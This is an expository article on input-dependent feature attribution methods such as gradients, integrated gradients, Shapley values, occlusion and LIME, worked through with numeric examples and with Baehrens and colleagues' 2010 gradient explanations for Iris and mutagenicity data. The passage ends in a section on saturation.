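# Input-dependent feature attributions: what saliency methods measure and how they work on non-image data

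## What attribution methods measure, and for which input

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output on one particular input. An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, and a score far from zero marks a feature that mattered for that output. Many of the best-known methods were developed around image classifiers, where the features are pixels and the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map, that researchers lay over the image. But the methods don't require images, and Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists table columns and words alongside pixels as possible features.

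The scores belong to one input. A feature can have a large score for one row of a table and a score of zero for the next row, with no change to the model in between. (The word "saliency" can confuse here. Strictly it means an attribution computed from the model's gradient, but many authors use it for attribution methods of every kind.)

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, called features, and returns a score. *Tabular Feature Attribution*, a tutorial for LIT, a Google tool for inspecting models, uses a classifier that predicts which of three species a penguin belongs to. Its features are the penguin's body mass in grams, its bill depth, bill length and flipper length in millimetres, its island and its sex. The classifier computes a score for each species, and an attribution explains one score at a time. A long flipper might raise the score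 for one species and lower it for another.

Classifiers usually convert their raw scores into probabilities, so even for a single class an analyst can explain either one. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a model adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and $x_1$ gets all the credit, 0.5. With both inputs at 100, the output is still about 1 and each input gets 0.25, so the credit for $x_1$ halves although its value is the same. If the analyst explains the raw sum instead, $x_1$ gets a credit of 100 in both cases, which is why the paper recommends explaining the raw score.

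The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and every other feature stays fixed. The gradient is the list of all $d$ partial derivatives, which a neural network can compute in one backward pass. For most models the gradient depends on $x$, so in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) write an attribution method as a function $\phi(x, f)$ of the input and the model.

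### Sensitivity and contribution

"How much does this feature matter?" can be a request for either of two quantities, and they can rank the features in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate them with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

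Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar in the second investment brings in almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly at this input.

An investor who holds 100,000 dollars of the first investment and 1,000 of the second ends up with 115,000 dollars, 105,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second. (The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000, which doesn't fit its own total of 115,000.) The 105,000 and 10,000 are contributions, meaning how much of the output, compared with some reference point, the analyst credits to each feature. Adding a second investor with the holdings swapped makes the difference clear.

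| Investor | Holdings ($x_1$; $x_2$) | Sensitivity | Contribution | Final capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000; 1,000 | 1.05; 10 | 105,000; 10,000 | 115,000 |
| Second | 1,000; 100,000 | 1.05; 10 | 1,050; 1,000,000 | 1,001,050 |

The investors have the same sensitivities but very different contributions. For the first investor, the largest sensitivity and the largest contribution belong to different investments. These results don't conflict, because sensitivities are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, while contributions explain where the money came from.

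Papers use "local" and "global" attribution inconsistently, so a method's formula is a safer guide to what it measures than its label. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local attribution" and contribution "global attribution", although both describe a single input. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), as in most recent work, a "local" attribution is any list of scores for one prediction, and "global" normally refers to a whole dataset. Taimeskhanov and Garreau nearly reverse Ancona's usage. For a linear model, they call the coefficients global and the products of coefficient and feature value local. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) calls gradients "local sensitivity" and places SHAP, a method that scores individual predictions, under "global relevance".

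### The methods and their formulas

**Gradient saliency** is the size of each partial derivative:

$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A high gradient saliency score means that a small change in the feature would change the output a lot. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this measure to deep image classifiers. If the score for a class is linear in the pixels, $w^\top I + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ gives the importance of its pixel for every image. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score at $I_0$. The sizes of these derivatives therefore give the importance of each pixel, but only for images near $I_0$.

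Simonyan and colleagues computed the map in a single backward pass, taking the largest derivative across the colour channels of each pixel. They then used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, with a network trained only on image labels. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was also trained on object locations. The maps therefore contained information about where objects were, but this does not show that they describe how the network reached its answer.

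**Gradient times input** multiplies the signed derivative by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much the output would fall if the feature went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. Shrikumar and colleagues found that the multiplication made image maps much clearer. It also changes what the score measures, from the output's sensitivity to a feature to the feature's approximate contribution. In the investment model, it gives exactly the contributions in the table.

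Every contribution needs a **baseline**, written $x'$: a reference input, or a set of them, that stands for the features being absent. For the investors it was a person who had invested nothing. For images, analysts often use a black picture. With a baseline in hand one can ask for **completeness**, the property that the scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

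Other authors call the same property summation to delta, efficiency or local accuracy. Completeness fixes the total and leaves open how to divide it.

**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

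Integrated gradients scores each feature by multiplying its distance from the baseline by its average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, because integrating the gradient along a path gives the total change in output. In practice, a program averages the gradients at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral.

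**Occlusion** needs no gradient at all:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)$$

A feature's score is the drop in output when that feature is set to its baseline value and the others are left unchanged. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied this idea in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position. They wanted to know whether the output depended on the object or its surroundings.

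The **Shapley value** comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The formula looks worse than it is. Put the features in a random order, reveal them one by one, and note how much the output moves when feature $i$ arrives; the Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name **SHAP** to Shapley values in which $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the known features, and the name now covers a family of ways to compute or approximate them. They proved that, once $v$ is fixed, no other additive scores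 satisfy completeness together with two further conditions: absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes its effect larger in every combination. The cost is the drawback. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features.

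**LIME**, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one near the input:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

A program makes many altered copies $z$ of the input by switching parts of it off, and runs the model on each. For each copy, a list of ones and zeros $z'$ records which parts stayed on. The program then fits a linear function $g$ of $z'$ to the model's outputs, weighting each copy by $\pi_x(z)$, which is larger for copies closer to the original. A penalty $\Omega$ limits how many parts $g$ uses, for instance to at most ten words. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. They need not add up to any particular value, but Lundberg and Lee showed that with one choice of weights and no penalty, the same regression returns Shapley values.

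These methods can give different scores, all correctly calculated, for a function simple enough to check by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), where the output is 1, with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the scores (1, 0), because $x_1$ is always the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value is (½, ½), because the feature added second produces the whole increase, and each is added second half the time. Occlusion gives (1, 1), because removing either feature brings the output to zero. These scores sum to 2 rather than 1, which violates completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one of the first two answers "seems somewhat subjective".

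### Why the scores change from input to input

Some of the variation comes from the feature's own value. The linear model is the same for both investors, and their contributions differ only because their holdings do. Lundberg and Lee's formula for SHAP values in a linear model with independent features is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, where $w_i$ is the coefficient and $\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ is the feature's average. Even in a model this simple, a feature's score changes from row to row as its value changes.

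Attribution methods can also disagree because a function's slope changes. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 0.5$ the gradient is 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of $x = 0$. Integrated gradients gives 1, because the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, and its average of 0.5 is multiplied by the distance of 2. A value of 0 correctly indicates that raising $x$ further would not increase the output, but it is a poor measure of how much $x$ has contributed.

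Features can also interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. In $f = x_1 x_2$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so $x_1$ can have scores of opposite sign in two inputs where its value is the same.

A feature's contribution also depends on the choice of baseline and the feature's distance from it. A feature at its baseline value gets a contribution of zero from occlusion, integrated gradients and single-baseline Shapley values, whatever the model does with it. With a baseline of zero, for example, an applicant with no debts gets a contribution of zero for debt, even if debts would have lowered their score. Changing the baseline can also change the sign of a contribution. If we compare the first investor with the average of the two investors, who holds 50,500 dollars of each investment, instead of with somebody who holds nothing, the contribution of $x_2$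 goes from +10,000 to −495,000, because the first investor's money in the second investment earned something, but far less than the average holding would have. Sarpong and Commey make a similar point with $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where integrated gradients gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0).

When the baseline is a set of rows instead of a single row, the analyst must choose how to fill in an absent feature. Marginal removal draws the feature's value from the data regardless of the known features, while conditional removal draws a value that fits them. For a heavy penguin with its flipper length hidden, marginal removal may supply the flipper length of a very small bird, so the model has to score an animal unlike any in its training data. Conditional removal avoids this but requires estimating which flipper lengths go with which weights. The two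 methods agree in general only if the features are independent, which table columns seldom are. Both use other rows to explain this one. *VARSHAP* (2025) criticizes SHAP for this, arguing that scores that depend on the whole dataset's distribution cannot fully capture the model's behaviour near one input.

A feature has a single sensitivity score for all inputs only if the model's gradient with respect to it is constant. In a linear model, this gradient is the feature's coefficient everywhere, although the feature's contribution still varies with the input. A network built from rectified linear units, which output $\max(0, z)$, is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each region of the input space but can jump at the border. Some attributions follow the same pattern, a property called weak dependence. A decision tree's output is constant within each region, so its gradient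 there is zero and does not show which features the tree uses.

Attribution methods also agree with each other when the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues tested whether the scores of any group of features add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. They proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and two related methods pass this test for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, and that all five then give identical scores. One number per feature is not enough to describe how features act together. On film reviews, the methods coincided for a very shallow network, in which each word counted more or less independently of its context, but differed for a recurrent network. Taimeskhanov and Garreau add a bound for smooth models. Any method that satisfies completeness and a few other common conditions equals the gradient times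 the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder whose maximum size grows with the model's curvature. Such methods can therefore disagree more when the model is more curved.

### One row, the whole table, and the missing picture

Global importance is one score per feature for a whole model and dataset. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the most direct version, permutation importance, which shuffles a column and records how much worse the model gets. SAGE, a Shapley-based measure, divides the model's accuracy among the features. These scores cannot replace attributions for individual inputs because, as Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out, a feature that is important globally may be unimportant for a given input, and vice versa. Attributions for individual inputs can be averaged to give one score per feature. LIT, for example, computes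 SHAP values for each penguin and reports the mean, minimum, median and maximum for each feature. But a mean near zero could mean that the feature has no effect for any penguin, or that it raises the model's output for half of them and lowers it for the other half.

Averaging of this kind makes sense because a column means the same thing in every row. Flipper length is the same measurement for every penguin, whereas the top-left pixel may show sky in one photograph and fur in the next. Comparing a feature's scores across inputs is therefore far more informative for tables than for raw images.

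Sensitivities also depend on each column's units. The derivative with respect to body mass is a change in score per gram. If the same weights are recorded in kilograms, the derivative becomes a thousand times larger, although the predictions stay the same. Ranking columns measured in grams and millimetres by raw gradient is therefore meaningless until the analyst puts them on a common scale, for example by dividing each one by its standard deviation. Pixels already share a scale, so this problem hardly arises for image saliency. Contributions don't change with the units, because the value shrinks by the same factor by which the slope grows.

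A categorical column, such as one that records an island, has no gradient because its value can't change by a small amount. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026), which works with medical tables, therefore uses gradients only for numeric columns. For categorical ones it uses attention weights, which control how much a transformer draws on each feature, and it notes that these can be noisy for individual patients. Integrated gradients has a further problem with tables because it follows a straight line between two inputs. A photograph can fade smoothly to black, but a point halfway between two table rows may not correspond to anything that could exist. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the straight line with a path that gradually reveals each feature through values that occur in the data. Its results on tables were competitive but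 more mixed than on images, so the right path for a table is still an open question.

Attributions for non-image data are also hard to judge by eye. In one of Molnar's examples, a network labels a photograph of a dog with a book as "greyhound", and one popular method highlights only the book. Anybody can see that something is odd, even if it remains unclear whether the method failed or the network really used the book. By contrast, a score of 0.3 for bill depth looks neither right nor wrong. Visual judgement is not very reliable for images either, and Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations that match their own expectations over ones that reflect what the network does. Faithfulness, the agreement between an attribution and what the model computes, can instead be measured by a stated test. The test has to fit the claim, and *AGOP-IxG* (2026) observes that removing the top-ranked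 features and retraining the model checks a global ranking, not the explanation of a single row.

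## Iris flowers and toxic molecules: gradient explanations in 2010

Researchers used gradients to explain single predictions about flowers and molecules before the practice became common for images. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) proposed explaining a classifier's decision by the gradient of its class probability at the data point. Their preprint appeared in December 2009, four years before the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, who cite it as an earlier use of a similar technique. The paper's examples used flower measurements, counts of chemical groups, and small scanned images of handwritten twos and eights.

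Baehrens and colleagues were dissatisfied with feature selection, which looks for the columns a model needs to predict well across a whole dataset. They called this an "ensemble view", which can miss a feature whose effects run in opposite directions in different parts of the data. They overstated when they wrote that decision trees were the only classifiers that explained individual predictions, since their review of related work includes Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who in 2008 explained single predictions by leaving features out.

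### What earlier sensitivity analysis averaged over

By the early 1990s, engineers were computing the derivatives of neural networks with respect to their inputs, usually to decide which inputs to keep. Steppe (1994), in *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, describes a "saliency" measure by Dennis Ruck that adds up derivatives over every training row and every output class. For each row, the calculation also moves each feature in turn across its whole range. Ruck took absolute values so that positive and negative derivatives could not cancel, but this also removed any information about direction. In this literature, including the 1997 survey *Feature Saliency Measures*, "saliency" meant a score for a feature in general.

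Ecologists did something similar. In a special issue of *Ecological Modelling* that Lek and Guegan (1999) edited, Dimopoulos and colleagues trained a network to predict the lead content of grass in Athens from six descriptors of the surroundings. They computed the derivatives for each of 140 samples and summed their squares. Distance from the street had the largest total at 340, followed by traffic volume at 138, and vegetation height had the smallest at 3. Unlike the total, their plot of the individual derivatives for distance shows that lead fell steeply with distance near the street and hardly at all beyond 45 metres.

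*Neural Nets Tell Why* (1991), an article for programmers by Klimasauskas, came closer to explaining individual cases. Klimasauskas imagines a credit network that gives an applicant a score of 0.30, where a score below 0.5 means refusal. Raising income by 10% lifts the score to 0.60, cutting expenses by 10% lifts it to 0.40, and owning a home instead of renting lifts it only to 0.31. Klimasauskas concludes that low income is the main reason for the refusal, and warns that home ownership might be the most important factor for another applicant.

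Some current software keeps the derivatives for every case, rather than those for one case or a single total. For example, the R package that Portela González and colleagues describe in *Sensitivity Analysis of Neural Networks* defines a feature's importance as the distribution, over the training points, of the derivatives of the network's output with respect to that feature.

### The explanation vector

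For a model with two classes, let $p(x)$ be the probability it assigns to the positive class. The explanation vector of a point $x_0$ is the gradient there:

$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\,\big|_{x = x_0}$$

The size of each entry gives the output's sensitivity to one feature, and its sign shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability. (Gradient saliency, as Simonyan and colleagues later defined it, discards the sign.) The formula doesn't use the true label, so an analyst can apply it to wrong predictions as well as right ones.

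Baehrens and colleagues illustrate the idea with points in a plane, where one class fills a right-angled triangle whose two short sides are parallel to the axes. Feature selection correctly finds that the two coordinates are equally important. However, a point near the vertical side changes class if it moves left or right but not up or down, so only the horizontal coordinate matters there. Only the vertical coordinate matters near the horizontal side, while both contribute along the hypotenuse and at the corners.

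### Two reasons for the same label

The Iris dataset, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, records the length and width of the petals and sepals of 150 flowers from three species. Baehrens and colleagues used a classifier to separate one species, *Iris versicolor*, from the other two, *setosa* and *virginica*, which they merged into one class. They put all four measurements on a common scale and randomly split the flowers into 100 for training and 50 for testing. The classifier was $k$-nearest neighbours with $k = 4$, which labels a flower by a vote among the four most similar training flowers. It misclassified 3 training flowers and 4 test flowers, a test error of 8%.

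Petal size mattered most. *Setosa* flowers have smaller petals than *versicolor*, and *virginica* flowers have larger ones. In this experiment the vectors showed how the measurements would have to change for a flower to leave its class, so they pointed towards larger petals for *setosa* and smaller petals for *virginica*. The explanations for these two species therefore had opposite signs, even though the species shared a label.

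A single score per feature would hide this. Averaging the signed derivatives would partly cancel the values for the two species. Ruck's absolute values would rank petals highest, but they wouldn't show that the class contains one group with small petals and another with large ones.

### Gradients from a copy of the model

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no useful gradient. Its vote stays the same while a flower's measurements change slightly, then jumps when a different training flower becomes one of the four nearest. Baehrens and colleagues therefore built a smooth approximation of the classifier and took its gradient instead.

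The copy is a Parzen-window estimate, which works by placing a small bell-shaped bump on every training point. First the classifier labels each training point $x_i$ with its own prediction $g(x_i)$, which may differ from the true label. The copy's probability for class $c$ at a point $x$ is then the share of the total bump height at $x$ that comes from points with that label:

$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,g(x_i)=c} k_\sigma(x - x_i)}{\sum_i k_\sigma(x - x_i)}, \qquad k_\sigma(z) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

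The copy is a smooth function, so it has a gradient everywhere. Its only setting is the width $\sigma$ of the bumps, which the analyst chooses so that the copy's labels disagree with the classifier's as rarely as possible. For the Iris flowers, the best width was 0.26, and the copy had an error of 3%.

But a copy can match nearly all the labels and still have misleading gradients, because the labels mark the border between classes but give very little information about the slopes on either side of it. Baehrens and colleagues show this with a support vector machine, a classifier that compares each input with selected training points. The narrow bumps that best reproduced its labels gave nonzero gradients only at the border. With wider bumps, the gradients inside each region pointed towards the other class, which is more useful in practice but describes the original model less exactly. When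 the bumps were too wide, only two directions remained, and some of the vectors pointed the wrong way.

The method also can't distinguish between two classifiers that assign the same labels, even if they arrive at them differently. It must be applied carefully when there are many features, although the analyst can use the original classifier to label as many extra points as the copy requires. LIME, which also relies on a stand-in for the model, faces a related difficulty.

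It is sometimes possible to do without a copy. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, a group that again includes Klaus-Robert Müller from the 2010 paper, rewrote nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines as neural networks with exactly the same decision border. For nearest neighbours, each unit in the first layer takes two training points from opposite classes, $u_i$ and $u_j$, and computes how much closer the input is to the first:

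$$z_{ij} = \|x - u_j\|^2 - \|x - u_i\|^2$$

The squares of $x$ cancel, leaving a linear function with an obvious direction. Two more layers select the comparisons that decide the vote, and a backward pass then distributes the output over the features.

Bley and colleagues tested the scores by removing features in order of importance and recording how soon the classification flipped. For nearest neighbours, their method beat occlusion and SHAP on 9 of 11 datasets, most of them tabular. SHAP might have done better with more computation, since they estimated its scores from only ten random feature orders. The rewriting is exact, but the backward pass uses an approximation and has its own settings.

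### Which parts of a molecule make it toxic

The largest experiment in the 2010 paper concerned mutagenicity, the tendency of a chemical to damage DNA, which drug developers need to rule out. Baehrens and colleagues used results from the Ames test, a standard laboratory test for mutagenicity, on 6,512 compounds. They trained on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested on the other 4,512. They represented each compound by 142 counts of how often various chemical groups occur in the molecule.

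The model was a Gaussian process classifier, which outputs a smooth probability, so its gradient could be computed directly, without a copy. It was reasonably accurate. Given a random mutagenic compound and a random non-mutagenic one, it assigned the mutagenic one the higher probability 84% of the time.

Chemists already knew a good deal about which chemical groups affect mutagenicity. In 2005, Kazius, McGuire and Bursi had published a list of groups that tend to make a molecule mutagenic, called toxicophores, and groups that counteract them, called detoxicophores. The 142 features included ten toxicophores and five detoxicophores, but the model had no information about which ones they were.

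| Known groups | Direction of the gradients | Rank among 142 features by mean gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ten toxicophores | Positive for nine | Nine near the top, with a mean rank of 19; the other at 81 |
| Five detoxicophores | Negative for all five | Mean rank of 138 |

The five detoxicophores ranked almost as low as possible, since the last five places have a mean rank of 140. The toxicophore at rank 81, aromatic nitrosamine, occurs in very few compounds. The gradient accurately described the model, which had not learned this toxicophore's effect because the training set contained too few examples. The overall results held on ten further random splits of the data.

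These rankings are averages over thousands of molecules, though, so they describe the whole set rather than any one molecule. Steroids, a family of compounds built on four fused carbon rings that includes many hormones, provide a better argument for individual explanations. Epoxides, small rings containing an oxygen atom, are known toxicophores, and the gradient was positive for almost all other molecules containing one but just below zero for almost all steroids containing one. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic, and the model had learned this exception from the test results alone. A second toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, also seemed to have less effect in steroids. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this and describe the evidence as less clear.

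These gradients are hard to read as advice to chemists because they describe changes that nobody can make. A molecule can contain one epoxide or two, but not 1.1. Adding a whole group is a much larger step, and the slope may change over that step. The addition may also alter some of the other 141 counts.

Researchers still use mutagenicity data to test explanation methods. *NICE* (2026) uses a set of 4,337 molecules in which the correct explanation is the nitro and amino groups. The steroids are a reason to be cautious about such answer keys, because a group that is toxic in most molecules may be irrelevant in a particular one. Recent methods also find differences between individual molecules. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) gives each atom a signed score. In one mutagenic molecule, the positive score is concentrated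 on the nitrogen of a nitro group, while in another example negative scores dominate.

### Where the gradient is zero

A gradient explanation can be zero for the points that a model classifies most confidently. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points in a row, with the middle cluster in one class and the outer two in the other. Only the horizontal coordinate $x_1$ affects the class. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of the middle class peaks, so the explanation vector is all zeros and doesn't show that $x_1$ matters.

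Second derivatives can help at a peak. Suppose the probability of belonging to the *other* class is $1 - e^{-x_1^2}$ near the centre. Its first derivatives at $x_1 = 0$ are both zero, but its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue lies along $x_1$, which identifies the feature that matters. Its sign is arbitrary, as it should be, because moving either left or right leads to the other class.

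If the probability is flat over a whole region, the second derivatives are also zero and this remedy fails. Using wider bumps in a Parzen-window copy can restore a direction for points not too far from the border, with the loss of accuracy described above. Klimasauskas had noticed the same problem in 1991 and suggested increasing the change to each input until the output changes.

Even where the probability is not quite flat, its gradient can be tiny. The Gaussian process model computes a score $s(x)$ and converts it to a probability with the S-shaped curve $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, so that

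$$\nabla p(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-s(x)^2/2}\, \nabla s(x)$$

At the border between the classes, $s = 0$ and the exponential factor is 1. At $s = 3$, where the probability is about 99.9%, the factor is 0.011, so the same slope in the score produces a gradient 90 times smaller. Differences in the length of explanation vectors between molecules therefore partly reflect how confident the model is about each. The factor multiplies every entry of a vector equally, so it doesn't change the ranking of features within one molecule.

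The gradient's direction can also mislead at the edge of the data. Far from any training point, this model's probability returns to 0.5, so where it predicts the negative class, moving away from all the data raises the probability of the positive class. The gradient then points into empty space instead of towards any positive example. Baehrens and colleagues note that such vectors are usually too short to see in a plot, but rescaling every vector to the same length would hide this. Integrated gradients does not rely on the slope at a single point, so it can still attribute the output to a feature where the output is flat.

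## A function of two variables: five methods at three inputs

Because integrated gradients adds up slopes all the way from the baseline, its scores can differ between two inputs that the model treats in exactly the same way. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show this with a function of two variables:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if both inputs are at most 1} \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if both inputs are above 1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

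Near the origin, $x_2$ has three times the weight of $x_1$. When both inputs exceed 1, the weights swap. Srinivas and Fleuret apply integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) at (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4), all in the region where $x_1$ has the larger weight.

### The calculations

Near each of the three points, the function equals $3x_1 + x_2$, so the gradient is (3, 1) at all three. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by its feature's value, which at (4, 4) gives 3 × 4 = 12 and 1 × 4 = 4.

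For integrated gradients, the straight line from (0, 0) to a point $(a, a)$ follows the first rule as far as (1, 1) and the second rule from there on. On the first stretch each feature moves by 1, with slopes of 1 and 3, which adds (1, 3) to the scores. On the second stretch each feature moves by $a - 1$, with slopes of 3 and 1. The scores are therefore

$$\big(1 + 3(a-1),\; 3 + (a-1)\big) = (3a - 2,\; a + 2)$$

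which at $a = 4$ gives (10, 6).

Computing Shapley values requires the output when one feature is present and the other is at its baseline of 0. Marginal or conditional removal would instead fill in the absent feature from data. Both $f(4, 0)$ and $f(0, 4)$ are 0, because only one input is above 1. The feature added first therefore doesn't change the output, and the second raises it by 16. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so its contribution averages 8. Occlusion compares the full output with the output after one feature is reset to 0, which gives 16 − 0 = 16 for both.

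| Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (4.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 3) | (6, 6) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (6, 2) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (8, 8) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (12, 4) | (10, 6) | (8, 8) | (16, 16) |

Only integrated gradients reverses its ranking of the two features. It ranks $x_2$ higher at (1.5, 1.5), both equally at (2, 2), and $x_1$ higher at (4, 4).

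The function is unusual in that it jumps. Its value at (1, 0.5) is 2.5, but it drops to 0 as soon as $x_1$ passes 1. Sundararajan and colleagues proved completeness only for functions that are continuous everywhere, and integrated gradients works here because the diagonal happens to avoid the jumps. The line to (4, 2) crosses two jumps, so the scores there, (7, 2.5), add up to 9.5 instead of the output, 14. Networks of rectified linear units are continuous and don't have this problem, but decision trees do.

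### Two reasons for a score to change

A feature's score can change between inputs because the model's local rule changes. The gradient is (1, 3) at (0.5, 0.5) and (3, 1) at (1.5, 1.5). A contribution can also change because the input is further from the baseline, even if the local rule stays the same. Moving the input from (2, 2) to (4, 4) increases each feature by two while the gradient stays at (3, 1), so the integrated gradients increase by (6, 2), from (4, 4) to (10, 6).

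Both the distance and the average slopes along the line differ between the two points. At (1.5, 1.5), the distance is 1.5 and the average slopes are 1.67 and 2.33. At (4, 4), the distance is 4 and the slopes average 2.5 and 1.5. The averages differ because the first rule covers two-thirds of the shorter line and a quarter of the longer one.

A model can weigh the features the same way in two rows of a table even if $x_2$ has the larger contribution in one row and $x_1$ in the other. That is the case here, and you can see it by looking at the gradients as well as the contributions.

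### Why one map cannot do both jobs

The gradient has a property that integrated gradients lacks, which Srinivas and Fleuret call weak dependence. A method has this property if, for a piecewise-linear model, its scores within each linear region depend only on that region's weights and intercept (the constant term), so they are the same everywhere in the region.

If completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output, it conflicts with weak dependence, because the output rises from 6 to 16 between the first and third points while a fixed list of scores has a fixed sum. Srinivas and Fleuret use a looser definition of completeness, which requires only that some formula, not necessarily a sum, can recover the output from the saliency map and the input. (With a baseline, the formula must recover the change in output from the two points and their maps.) They prove the stronger result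 that no saliency map can, in general, satisfy both this looser requirement and weak dependence.

The proof counts numbers. A linear rule in $D$ variables has $D + 1$ parameters, namely $D$ weights and an intercept, whereas a saliency map has only $D$ numbers. Different rules must therefore share a map. The rules $3x_1 + x_2$ and $3x_1 + x_2 + 5$, for example, both have the gradient (3, 1), and nobody who knows only this gradient and the input (4, 4) can tell whether the output is 16 or 21. A different kind of map could record the intercept, but then it would lose information about the weights. (Strictly, the argument needs the map to vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise a contrived map could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.)

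There are exceptions when the baseline and the input lie in the same linear region, because the intercept cancels out of the change in output, and when the rules have no intercepts. The example function has no intercepts, so one can recover its output at (4, 4) from the gradient as 3 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 16. It therefore shows that integrated gradients lacks weak dependence, but the two properties don't conflict for this function under the looser definition.

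*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses the second exception to design networks. Removing every bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, makes gradient times input equal to integrated gradients with a zero baseline. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the output, so the slopes stay constant along any line from the origin. In the example they change at (1, 1), so the two methods differ there even though neither rule has an intercept. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, removing the biases reduced accuracy only marginally. But a network without biases always outputs 0 when every input is 0. In a table with standardized columns, that input is the average row, and a model that must predict 0 for it may predict poorly.

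### Saturation, and what each side gets right

The best argument for contributions is saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect and the output no longer changes as the feature increases. If a penguin classifier's score for one species levels off at a flipper length of 210 mm, the gradient with respect to flipper length is zero for a bird with 230 mm flippers, even though its long flippers may be the main reason for its high score.

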